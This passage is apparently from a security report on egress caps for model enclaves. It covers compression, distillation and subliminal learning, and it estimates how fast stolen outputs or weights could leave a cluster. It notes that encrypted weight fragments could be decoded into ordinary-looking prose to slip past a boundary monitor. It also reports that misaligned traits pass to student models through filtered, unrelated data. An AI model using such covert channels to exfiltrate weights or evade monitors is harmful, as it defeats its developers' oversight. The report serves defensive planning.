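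A single number per token is a noisy signal. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek argues that using one can make training unstable, and instead uses the teacher's probabilities for the full vocabulary, which it rebuilds from stored hidden states. With that method, 100 GB a day would cover only 12 million tokens, even if the hidden states were as small as Qwen3-8B's. A tight cap on data leaving the cluster therefore pushes a developer towards the noisier method. The survey also lists training software that can already run the teacher on a separate server, which is roughly the arrangement an enclave would need.

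The method also works for agents. In the standard form that *Muted Distillation* (2026) describes, the teacher scores every token of the student's thoughts and commands. Tool results, such as file contents, need no scores, so they add nothing to the data leaving the cluster.

Grades and preferences are smaller still. A judgement about which of two answers is better takes one bit, a mark out of ten takes 3.3 bits, and a choice of the best among N answers takes log₂ N bits. A million pairwise preferences fit in 125 kilobytes, but the student learns very little from each one. Each one shows which of the student's answers was better, but not which step made the difference or what an even better answer would look like. The student therefore has to produce a lot of text to learn from a few bits, and all of that text has to go into the enclave.

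The table compares the forms. The last row assumes answers of 1,000 tokens, judged in pairs.

| Form of output | Bytes out per token | For a trillion tokens | Student's text must go in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full logits, Qwen3-8B | 303,872 | 304 PB | no |
| Final hidden state, Qwen3-8B | 8,192 | 8.2 PB | no |
| Top 256 logits | 1,536 | 1.5 PB | no |
| Top 15 logits, as stored by Ghita and Desai | 128 | 128 TB | no |
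| 12 sampled tokens, Anshumann and colleagues | 36 | 36 TB | no |
| Plain text | 4 | 4 TB | no |
| One log-probability per token | 2 | 2 TB | yes |
| One preference per pair of answers | 0.00006 | 63 MB | yes |

Records of agents at work are mostly plain text, and they often contain long passages that the model didn't write, such as web pages, source files and error messages. If the tools run outside the enclave, copies of these passages are already outside, and only the model's own words have to leave. Images and video are much larger than text. A compressed screenshot of 400 kilobytes takes up as much space as 100,000 tokens of text, and an hour of video at 5 megabits per second takes up 2.25 GB, as much as 560 million tokens. Image and video files are usually compressed already, so the savings described below apply mainly to text.

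### Entropy and arithmetic coding

Text compresses well because much of it is predictable. If a model gives the next token a probability p, an efficient code spends −log₂ p bits on it. That is one bit for a token with a probability of 50%, 0.15 bits at 90%, and ten bits for a token with one chance in a thousand. The average cost over everything a source might produce is the source's entropy:

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

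where P(x) is the probability of the message x. No lossless code, meaning one from which the decoder can restore the original exactly, can use fewer bits than this on average.

A real compressor doesn't know P and has to use a model's estimates, Q, which raises the average compressed length to H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q). The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from P. For an enclave, P describes the text that the teacher generates, and Q comes from a weaker model that the developer is willing to keep outside. The entropy term, H(P), reflects the randomness in the teacher's sampling among plausible continuations. A better outside model reduces only the divergence.

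Arithmetic coding comes very close to this limit. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the actual token's slice, divides that slice the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text. Three tokens with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 90% leave an interval of width 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.1125. Specifying a number inside that interval takes about −log₂ 0.1125 = 3.2 bits, plus a bit or two of rounding for the whole message. The decoder runs the same model, finds the slice that contains the number, writes the corresponding token and repeats.

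### How small generated text becomes

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measures how far these methods shrink text written by language models, with egress caps as one intended use. It reports compression ratios, the compressed size divided by the original, so lower is better. The common program gzip, which replaces repeated strings with references to earlier copies, gets about 0.33 on most text. In earlier work, arithmetic coding with a large language model reached about 0.1 on Wikipedia, which such models have usually seen in training.

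Rinberg and colleagues compressed chatbot conversations using Mistral-7B, a small open model, and got a compression ratio of 0.18. They then sorted a large set of real conversations by topic and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, for each of ten topics. The matching adapter lowered the ratio to 0.09. Even the wrong adapter gave 0.13 on average, because it had learned how chatbots write. Using an automatic selector that saw only the user's prompt gave 0.10, even though it picked the right adapter just 55% of the time. On a second set of conversations, adapters improved the ratio from 0.17 to 0.10.

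Rinberg and colleagues calculate the chat ratios against an unusual baseline of about 15 bits per token, which is enough to give each of Mistral's 32,000 tokens its own number. Plain text takes about 32 bits per token. A ratio of 0.09 means about 1.4 bits per token, or roughly 0.04 of the size of plain text. The base model's ratio of 0.18 means 2.7 bits per token, or roughly 0.08 of the size of plain text. These are good results, but still well above the 0.1 bits per token that Greenblatt had hoped for in the original proposal for upload limits.

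These experiments did not include a synthetic training corpus, and the gain from adapters varies a lot with the text. On Wikipedia articles, adapters improved the average ratio only from 0.176 to 0.148. Without adapters, chatbot text and Wikipedia compress almost equally well. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that chatbot text is about twice as compressible, but they compare chat with adapters to Wikipedia without them. Some of the 50 groups of Wikipedia passages did much better than the average, and the best reached 0.044, probably because of its tables, lists and formulaic entries. Much synthetic data comes from a few prompts applied millions of times, so it may be closer to that group than to the average article. The developer could also train adapters outside the enclave, on the part of the corpus that has already arrived, and copy them in without using any of the cap.

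In the running example, an enclave that holds a 2 TB model must send out a trillion tokens within 10 days. Compressing the corpus to even a tenth of its plain-text size shrinks it from 4 TB to 400 GB, which fits under a cap of 40 GB a day. At that rate, copying out the weights would take 50 days, compared with 5 days under the 400 GB daily cap that plain text would need.

| Compression | Size of the corpus | Cap for delivery in 10 days | Minimum time to copy 2 TB of weights |
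| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 TB | 400 GB a day | 5 days |
| gzip, ratio 0.33 | 1.3 TB | 132 GB a day | 15 days |
| Language model, ratio 0.1 | 400 GB | 40 GB a day | 50 days |
| Language model with adapters, 1.4 bits per token | 171 GB | 17 GB a day | 117 days |

The last row assumes that the corpus compresses as well as chat.

This compression doesn't reduce the data's value. The decoder restores every word, so the 400 GB file carries as much of the teacher's ability as the 4 TB original. A thief who steals the smaller file can recover the whole corpus if they also have the shared model, which may be public.

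### What the decoder needs

Decompression on this scale takes a lot of computing power. The decoder must recover each token before it can predict the next, so it works through a document about as slowly as a model writes one. At the speed that Niklaus and colleagues measured for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, decoding a trillion tokens in 10 days would occupy about 126 GPUs. Mistral-7B, about four times as large, would need more, but still far fewer than the roughly 3,800 GPUs that a 70-billion-parameter model would need to write the corpus in the same time.

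The encoder and decoder must also compute identical probabilities. Language models often give slightly different results on different hardware, or when they process requests in different batches. One small mismatch can make the decoder choose a wrong token, and every later prediction then builds on that error. Rinberg and colleagues limit the damage by restarting the code about every 64 tokens, which they estimate adds roughly an eighth of a bit per token. They also tried adding checksums and extra bits that realign the two sides, and reached 0.75 bits per token on 90 transcripts of models' questions and answers, against a theoretical minimum of 0.45. Such schemes suit training data better than live chat because a developer can resend or drop a damaged block.

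Compressed text is also harder to inspect. Good compression makes data look random, as encryption does, so a monitor at the boundary has to decompress the stream before reading it. Even the decompressed text can mislead the monitor, because an arithmetic decoder turns random bits into text that is plausible under its model. Encrypted pieces of the weights, sent in place of compressed documents, would therefore decode into fairly ordinary prose.

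### Shorter text instead of the same text

Lossy methods discard part of the original and can compress further. Rinberg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's largest model, solve competition mathematics problems and short programming tasks, and compressed the solutions with Mistral-7B. On the mathematics problems, the compression ratio was 0.073 for a single solution and 0.063 for the most compressible of ten. When they asked Opus to rewrite its solution as briefly as possible while leaving enough to infer the answer, the ratio fell to 0.039, or 0.034 for the best of ten rewrites.

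Shortening a solution reduces its compressed size by less than the change in length suggests. In tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, rewriting cut a typical solution from about 2,100 characters to 590 but only halved its compressed size. The rewrite removed stock phrases such as "Step 1" and "Therefore", which take up almost no space when compressed, so the remaining text needed nearly twice as many bits per character.

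Rinberg and colleagues tested the short versions by hiding the final answer before the rewrite and checking whether the model could work it out again from what was left. They also found that choosing the most compressible candidate changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. These tests suit a user who wants an answer, but they don't measure how much a student model would learn from the text. A short version could preserve the answer and still teach much less, because the rewrite may drop the steps the student needs. A weaker model outside the enclave could expand the short version, but the student would then be learning that model's explanation. Keeping only the most compressible candidates would also favour formulaic text and reduce the variety of the corpus.

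Taken at face value, a ratio of 0.03 would reduce the trillion-token corpus to 120 GB and raise the minimum theft time to 167 days. A developer cannot know how many tokens of ordinary text such rewrites are worth until someone trains student models on them.

### Ten yes/no answers

In the paper's most extreme method, Opus sends only ten yes/no answers instead of text. Haiku attempts a problem, writes ten questions about its own solution, and revises the solution after Opus answers them. In one example, Haiku had misread a programming task about the largest difference between "available pairs" of numbers. One of its questions was whether to compare values across all the pairs. Opus answered no, and Haiku corrected its program.

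Only the answers have to leave the enclave, at ten bits per problem, because a copy of Haiku inside, with the same prompt and settings, produces the same questions as the copy outside. If the two copies might differ, a separate one-way link can carry the questions in. Full solutions from Opus averaged between 164 and 1,083 tokens, depending on the benchmark, so the compression ratio ranges from 0.0037 to 0.0006.

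Rinberg and colleagues report a recovery rate, the share of problems Haiku first got wrong that it then got right. On problems that a stronger model could solve, the rate was 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. However, Haiku also gets another chance to think about each problem. To separate the effect of this extra chance from the effect of Opus's help, Haiku answered its own questions in a control condition.

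| Benchmark | Problems | Recovered with Haiku's own answers | Recovered with Opus's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 85 | 28.6% | 27.5% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
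| Short programs (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the recovery came from the second chance. Opus's answers added about two percentage points on average, and Haiku did better without them on two of the eight benchmarks. In the transcripts, Opus answered yes to every question in 31% of the successful cases, so it hadn't identified any mistakes.

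Even the small gain is uncertain, because Rinberg and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether Opus had access to the correct answers. In a variant where Opus had to rely on its own solutions and a judge could end the questioning early, Haiku recovered 22.0% of the problems with Opus's answers and 21.9% with its own. Asking 100 questions instead of ten produced small, inconsistent gains.

Better questions might improve recovery more. When Opus wrote the questions as well as the answers, recovery rose to 51.5% on the programming tasks and 13.1% on the expert questions. But a weaker model outside the enclave could not reproduce Opus's questions, so they would have to be sent out too, which would take far more than ten bits.

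As a source of training data, the protocol resembles grading more than compression, because the weaker model writes every word and the stronger one contributes only a few bits of correction. The stronger model's answers for a million problems would take up only 1.25 megabytes, but this evidence suggests the resulting solutions would be little better than those the weaker model could produce by checking its own work.

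### Weights shrink too

An intruder can also round the weights to lower precision. The published low-precision versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 are 0.28 to 0.5 times the size of the same models at 16 bits per parameter.

Text therefore shrinks more than weights do, but the defender gains less than the full tenfold reduction in text. If an intruder rounds the 2 TB model's 16-bit weights to Kimi K3's format, they could leave in 14 days instead of 50 under the cap of 40 GB a day. With neither the text nor the weights compressed, they would leave in 5 days, so compression on both sides gives the defender 2.8 times as long. A developer that already runs its model at four bits keeps most of the 50 days.

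## What experiments show about the ability that outputs carry

How much a student model learns from exported text depends only loosely on the text's size in bytes. Some datasets that could be exported in seconds under a cap of 100 GB a day have nearly doubled a student's score on hard mathematics problems. Others that would take a few hours have brought students close to the performance of teacher models twenty times their size. The gains are mostly in the kinds of task the dataset covers, and they depend on what the student had already learned.

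### From a thousand examples to 800,000

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the smallest dataset that would turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly competition mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace and a solution for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that were too easy, and picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring long traces. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on these examples in 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

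The student's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with the teacher's 60.0%. The score reached 56.7% when Muennighoff and colleagues inserted the word "Wait" each time the student was about to stop, making it continue its reasoning. Without those insertions, the student's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, rose from 49.0% to 56.6%.

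The 1,000 traces contain 4.7 million tokens, or about 19 MB. Under a cap of 100 GB a day, transferring them out would take 16 seconds. Google has not published the teacher model's size, but 19 MB is about 1/100,000 the size of the 2 TB example model. To stretch the transfer over 100 days, a cap would have to limit output to ten traces a day.

The Chinese company DeepSeek had worked at a much larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model R1, to train six smaller open models. The examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, or 17 GB, a fortieth of the size of R1's weights at one byte per parameter. They would take about four hours to leave the cluster. Generating them took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $10,000. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024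 AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1.

A smaller experiment with the same teacher and starting model shows roughly how quickly the returns fall. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), 920 examples from R1 raised the base version of Qwen2.5-32B from 16.8% to 61.2% on the 2024 AIME. At 10,000 tokens each, those examples would take up 37 MB and leave the cluster in about half a minute. They added 44 percentage points, and DeepSeek's 17 GB raised the score only 11 points higher. The comparison somewhat favors the small dataset, because its questions were past AIME problems, while DeepSeek's examples also covered code, science and writing. But the student also rose from 8.3% to 50.0% on the 2025 AIME.

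### Why so little text can do so much

Nineteen megabytes of text cannot contain much mathematics. The student's weights take up about 64 GB and already reflect trillions of tokens of pretraining, including a great deal of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student therefore already has the ability to reason, and that the 1,000 examples only activate it. They compare this to an earlier finding that about 1,000 well-chosen examples can be enough to teach a model to follow instructions.

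Several results fit this explanation. The model that Muennighoff and colleagues used as a grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions in the 1,000 examples as correct. Wrong answers would do more harm if the student were learning facts from them. The base version of Qwen2.5-32B averaged 16.8% on the AIME but solved 46.9% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, so it could already find many solutions, though not reliably. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, which on a 30-problem test is indistinguishable from the 50.0% reached with the 1,000 selected examples. Choosing the examples mattered more than adding to them, since 1,000 drawn at random gave only 36.7%.

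A student model seems to learn a way of working from the teacher's text. While DeepSeek was training R1-Zero, the predecessor of R1, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common in the model's reasoning. R1-Zero learned this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. A student that imitates the resulting reasoning traces can learn to check its work and backtrack without going through reinforcement learning itself.

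Activation can't be the whole explanation. When DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B for over 10,000 steps, with no examples from R1, the model reached 47.0% on the AIME. Distillation took the same model to 72.6%. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* reports that three other projects that used reinforcement learning on it, with 8,000 to 57,000 training problems, reached between 27.3% and 50.6%. If the traces had only activated an ability the model already had, reinforcement learning should have uncovered more of it. The teacher's text evidently contains methods that a student model of this size does not easily discover on its own, and a thief would gain those methods by taking the text.

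Some of the ability the student had before distillation may also have come from earlier teachers. Reasoning traces have been on the web since late 2024, so the pretraining data of later models probably includes some. Because of this possibility, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on an older model, released before the first reasoning models. As more generated text enters pretraining, new students should depend less on each new dataset.

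### Larger datasets and newer students

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset. The final dataset has 1.2 million examples in mathematics, code and science, all written by QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba. Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on this dataset raised its average score across 12 benchmarks from 24.0% to 55.3%, and its 2025 AIME score from 8.0% to 53.3%.

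At four bytes per token, a million traces of 10,000 tokens come to 40 GB, which would take under ten hours to leave the cluster at 100 GB a day. This dataset would be 48 GB, three quarters the size of QwQ-32B's weights at 16 bits per parameter, and would take eleven and a half hours.

The earlier versions of the dataset show how much its composition matters. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on a predecessor with 17,000 examples scored 12.7% on the 2025 AIME. The score rose to 25.3% with 114,000 examples, 38.7% with a million, and 53.3% with the final 1.2 million. The final version had only a fifth more examples than the one before it but raised the score by almost 15 points, mostly because of better questions and a different teacher. Guha and colleagues also found that having the teacher answer each question 16 times could substitute for finding new questions, and that removing wrong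 answers made no clear difference.

By 2026, even smaller students were scoring higher. In *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 448,000 examples from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The student scored 88.5% on the 2024 AIME and 83.3% on the 2025 AIME. In 2025, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student had scored 72.6% on the 2024 exam. Part of the improvement came from a better starting model, and part from choosing examples to suit the student. Yan and colleagues favoured answers in which the teacher was confident and the student was not. A thief who copies only finished text can't select examples this way, because it requires comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to the same text.

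Distillation also works for agents. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 records of agents using a computer's command line. The default teacher in their experiments was the Chinese model GLM-4.7. The student's score on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software problems, rose from 29.1% to 54.0%, and its average over seven agent benchmarks rose from 22.8% to 44.8%. If every record filled the 32,768 tokens that most of the experiments allowed, the dataset would be 13 GB.

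The table summarizes these experiments. The figures are based on four bytes per token throughout, and on 10,000 tokens per example where the project did not report a length. For the Gemini and GLM teachers, the comparison is with the 2 TB example model.

| Teacher and student | Examples | Size | Share of teacher's weights | Time at 100 GB a day | Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
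| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 | 19 MB | 0.001% | 16 seconds | AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen2.5-32B | 920 | 37 MB | 0.005% | 32 seconds | AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 to Qwen2.5-32B | 800,000 | 17 GB | 2.6% | 4 hours | AIME 2024 | 16.8% | 72.6% |
| QwQ-32B to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.2 million | 48 GB | 75% | 11.5 hours | AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 53.3% |
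| gpt-oss-120b to Qwen3-4B | 448,000 | 18 GB | 30% at four bits | 4 hours | AIME 2025 | | 83.3% |
| GLM-4.7 (default) to Qwen3-32B | 100,000 | up to 13 GB | up to 0.7% | 3 hours | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% |

Coding agents make large early gains, as models do in mathematics. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on fewer than 500 successful records raised one 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified by 14 points, though the student still solved only about a fifth of the problems. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) reports 61.7% for a distilled student with 30 billion parameters, and *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a rise from 22.0% to 64.0% for a similar model trained on a larger collection of software tasks. Both models outscored R1, which solved 49.2%, although the agents used different tools.

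Current agent datasets are larger but would still leave the cluster quickly. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of about 430,000 records, mostly from GLM-5.2. At 32,768 tokens each, the records would take up 56 GB and leave in less than 14 hours. At 100,000 tokens each, they would leave in less than two days.

A thief could also train a student model on fewer outputs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared one pass over 51,200 reasoning traces with 16 passes over 3,200 of them. All three student models did substantially better on mathematics and science with the smaller set. At 10,000 tokens per trace, that set is 128 MB and would leave the cluster in under two minutes.

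The teacher's own training also produces text that can train students. In *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), students trained on attempts the teacher had made during its reinforcement learning did almost as well as students trained in the usual way, on answers written for them afterwards. The saved attempts of a 4-billion-parameter mathematics teacher came to 167.7 million tokens, or about 670 MB. A developer that sends these training logs out of an enclave for analysis may therefore be exporting a distillation dataset without intending to.

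### Style, skills and knowledge

Early attempts at distillation were much less successful. In 2023, many projects trained open models on answers from ChatGPT, and human raters often liked the results. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that these models had picked up ChatGPT's style and become better at following instructions, but had made little progress in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. The raters had trouble noticing these weaknesses. The paper concluded that the best way to improve an open model was to start with a better base model.

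Base models have become far stronger since then, so a small dataset has more to activate. Teachers' outputs also now include the reasoning, whereas ChatGPT's answers mostly gave the result and a short explanation. A student can imitate the reasoning steps and use the same kind on problems it hasn't seen, so withholding reasoning traces makes distillation harder.

The old finding still holds for knowledge. Guha and colleagues' student fell from 12.7% to 10.2% on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions in many academic fields, while its mathematics scores rose sharply. None of the seven other models in their comparison beat 12.7%, including one trained on 3.9 million examples. Reasoning helps little when the student doesn't know the relevant fact, and 48 GB of mathematics, code and science solutions evidently did not contain many of the facts needed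 for this test.

Skills also transfer unevenly. Raoof and colleagues tested their student on five benchmarks that they had not used while designing their dataset. It improved from 6.8% to 47.8% on tasks with medical records and from 9.3% to 44.0% on financial ones, but only from 28.9% to 32.4% on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing in several languages. Scores also depended heavily on which tasks the dataset contained. A small student trained on 10,000 examples from one source of software bugs scored 32.3% on a subset of SWE-bench and 6.4% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. When trained instead on 10,000 examples from a computer-help forum, it scored 13.3% and 10.9%.

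Someone who steals an exported dataset gets mainly the abilities the developer was trying to teach. For example, a million customer-service conversations from a model that can also design computer viruses may reveal almost nothing about computer viruses.

### Student size and further training

DeepSeek trained all six student models on the same 800,000 examples, so its results show how much the student matters. LiveCodeBench, in the table, is a set of programming problems.

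| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 50.4% | 49.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher), 671 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

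Students' scores rise steeply with size up to 14 billion parameters and slowly after that. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student is no better at mathematics than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student, probably because Qwen models start out stronger in that subject.

With very small datasets, the size of the student matters even more. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) tested students of several sizes that had trained on the 1,000 examples of Muennighoff and colleagues. On the AIME, the students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters scored 6.7%, the one with 7 billion scored 10.0%, and the one with 32 billion scored 36.7%. (The last score is below the 50.0% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured, which shows how noisy a 30-problem test is.) In the same tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on DeepSeek's much larger dataset scored 40.0%. More data can therefore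 make up for some of a small student's weakness, but a thief with a good base model needs very little data.

Yan and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter student learned more from varied answers than from the teacher's most predictable ones. But doubling the set of varied answers from 50,000 to 100,000 did not improve the student's score on the 2024 AIME, and improved it by only 2.8 points on the 2025 AIME. They concluded that the student's capacity to absorb the teacher's behaviour had become the bottleneck.

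A distilled student isn't limited to its teacher's score, because it can keep learning from its own attempts through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek left out this step, though it expected large gains from it. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the results others got by applying it to the published students. On the 2024 AIME, the 32-billion-parameter student rose from 72.6% to 79.7%, level with R1, and a 7-billion-parameter student rose from 55.5% to 69.8%.

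Such gains were not automatic. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several models built on the 1.5-billion-parameter student and found that only one, DeepScaleR, had improved robustly. Still, this kind of training requires no more text from the teacher, so an egress cap on the teacher can't slow the progress of a thief who already has a good student, plenty of computing power and problems with checkable answers.

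### A scaling law for distillation

The experiments so far take a student that is already trained and train it further. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied the larger task of training a student from scratch on a teacher's probabilities. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of web text, and fitted an equation that predicts how good the student will be.

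The equation measures quality by cross-entropy, the average penalty a model incurs for giving a low probability to the token that actually comes next. Lower is better. The student's cross-entropy, L_S, depends on the teacher's, L_T, on the student's number of parameters, N, and on the number of tokens it trains on, n:

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L_alone))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ × f₁) × (A / N^α + B / n^β)^γ.

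L_alone is the cross-entropy the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are positive constants fitted to the experiments. Everything after L_T is the amount by which the student falls short of the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or is trained on more data, so a large enough student with enough data approaches the teacher's level.

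The middle part explains why a better teacher can produce a worse student. When the teacher is weak compared with what the student could achieve alone, the student copies it easily and the gap is close to zero. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but the gap widens, with the change occurring around L_T / L_alone = d₁. With a strong enough teacher, the gap widens faster than L_T falls, so the student gets worse, which Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T, and that the best L_T for a student falls steadily as the student gets larger.

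The equation predicted students' results to within about 1%. In some experiments, however, the student ended up better than its teacher, a result the equation as written cannot produce because the term it adds to L_T is always positive.

Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. If someone has to train the teacher first and will use it for only one student, ordinary pretraining produces a better student for the same computing power. If the teacher already exists, distillation works better until ordinary pretraining catches up, which takes more data for larger students. A thief is in the most favourable position because somebody else has paid for the teacher and its outputs, but a thief with enough public text and computing power still gains little from such data.

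An egress cap still causes a real delay for pretraining data. At 100 GB a day, 512 billion tokens of plain text would take 20 days to leave. Including the teacher's probabilities, in the compact form that Anshumann and colleagues devised, at 36 bytes per token, would extend that to about six months. Any of the post-training datasets in the earlier table could leave within a day under the same cap.

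The law is a limited guide to frontier models. It predicts cross-entropy on web pages, which is not a direct measure of problem-solving ability, and the largest model in the study is far smaller than the 2 TB example. The study's teachers had also learned from the same kind of web text as the students, whereas a teacher that has acquired new skills through reinforcement learning can offer something that more web text would not.

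The capacity gap seems to have a counterpart in reasoning. Guha and colleagues expected DeepSeek-R1 to be the best teacher because it outscored QwQ-32B by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and by 23 on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But students of QwQ-32B scored higher on average, by 1.9 points when trained on code examples and 2.6 when trained on mathematics. Raoof and colleagues likewise found that the strongest agent was not always the best teacher.

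Models also differ in how clearly they set out their reasoning, so capacity may not be the only reason. When Muennighoff and colleagues had R1 rewrite the traces for their 1,000 questions, their student's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worked less well than R1's. A developer therefore needs more than a model's benchmark scores to judge how much an export of its outputs would help a thief.

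### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments above, the student learned things that a reader could find in the text. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can also pick up a trait that the text doesn't mention, an effect they called subliminal learning. They published the work in *Nature* in 2026.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes the experiment. A researcher tells a teacher model that it loves owls, then asks it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter removes any answer that refers to owls. A student that starts from the same model trains on the remaining numbers, while a control student trains on numbers from a teacher that was not told this. When asked for its favourite animal, the student of the owl-loving teacher is more likely than the control to name the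 owl. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), misaligned behaviour can pass to a student in the same way, and the effect also appears in seven new kinds of task.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this, which *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) summarises. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that some extra training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. On any input, the two models' outputs then differ by about J × Δ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small training step of size η towards the teacher's output, using squared error, its weights move by η × Jᵀ × J × Δ. The overlap between this movement and Δ is

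η × ‖J × Δ‖²,

which can't be negative. The student's weights therefore move towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, whatever the input is about. In a small demonstration, a student learned to recognise handwritten digits well above chance without ever seeing a digit's label.

The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights. If the student started from different weights, J would be different and Δ would have no particular meaning for it. In most of the early experiments, the effect appeared reliably when teacher and student came from the same base model and mostly failed to appear when they didn't.

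Later work has weakened that condition. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is still most consistent within one model, but that traits can cross between models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites evidence that ordinary language can carry a trait between architectures, and that early attempts may have failed because they used number sequences. It also found that once a first student has acquired a trait, the trait fades only slowly as each student teaches the next. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) separately varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture of base models, and found that teacher and student did not have to share any of them.

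Researchers also disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found it only with LoRA, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found it without LoRA. Differences in models and prompts may explain the conflict. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) cites other work that found the effect brittle, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

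A model can pass on a trait through the scores it gives. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge scored them. The judge was the student's own base model, told to love a particular animal. Training on the scores shifted the student's preferences towards that animal. The shift was small, and other changes during training were 1.4 to 8.5 times as large, so the experiment had to compare pairs of students whose judges loved different animals. Replacing text with scores therefore doesn't fully protect the student from the scoring model's quirks, though it greatly reduces the number of bytes that leave an enclave.

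Subliminal learning is probably more of a problem for developers than a help to thieves. Traits pass most easily when the student and teacher share a base model, as a developer's models often do, and a filter that looks for suspicious content won't find anything to remove. A thief will usually start from another company's open model. Most of the language-model experiments have also concerned preferences and dispositions, and none used unrelated text to give a student a skill like solving AIME problems. To copy such a skill, a thief still needs text in which the teacher solves problems.

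## What distillation through public access shows, and how it compares with stolen weights

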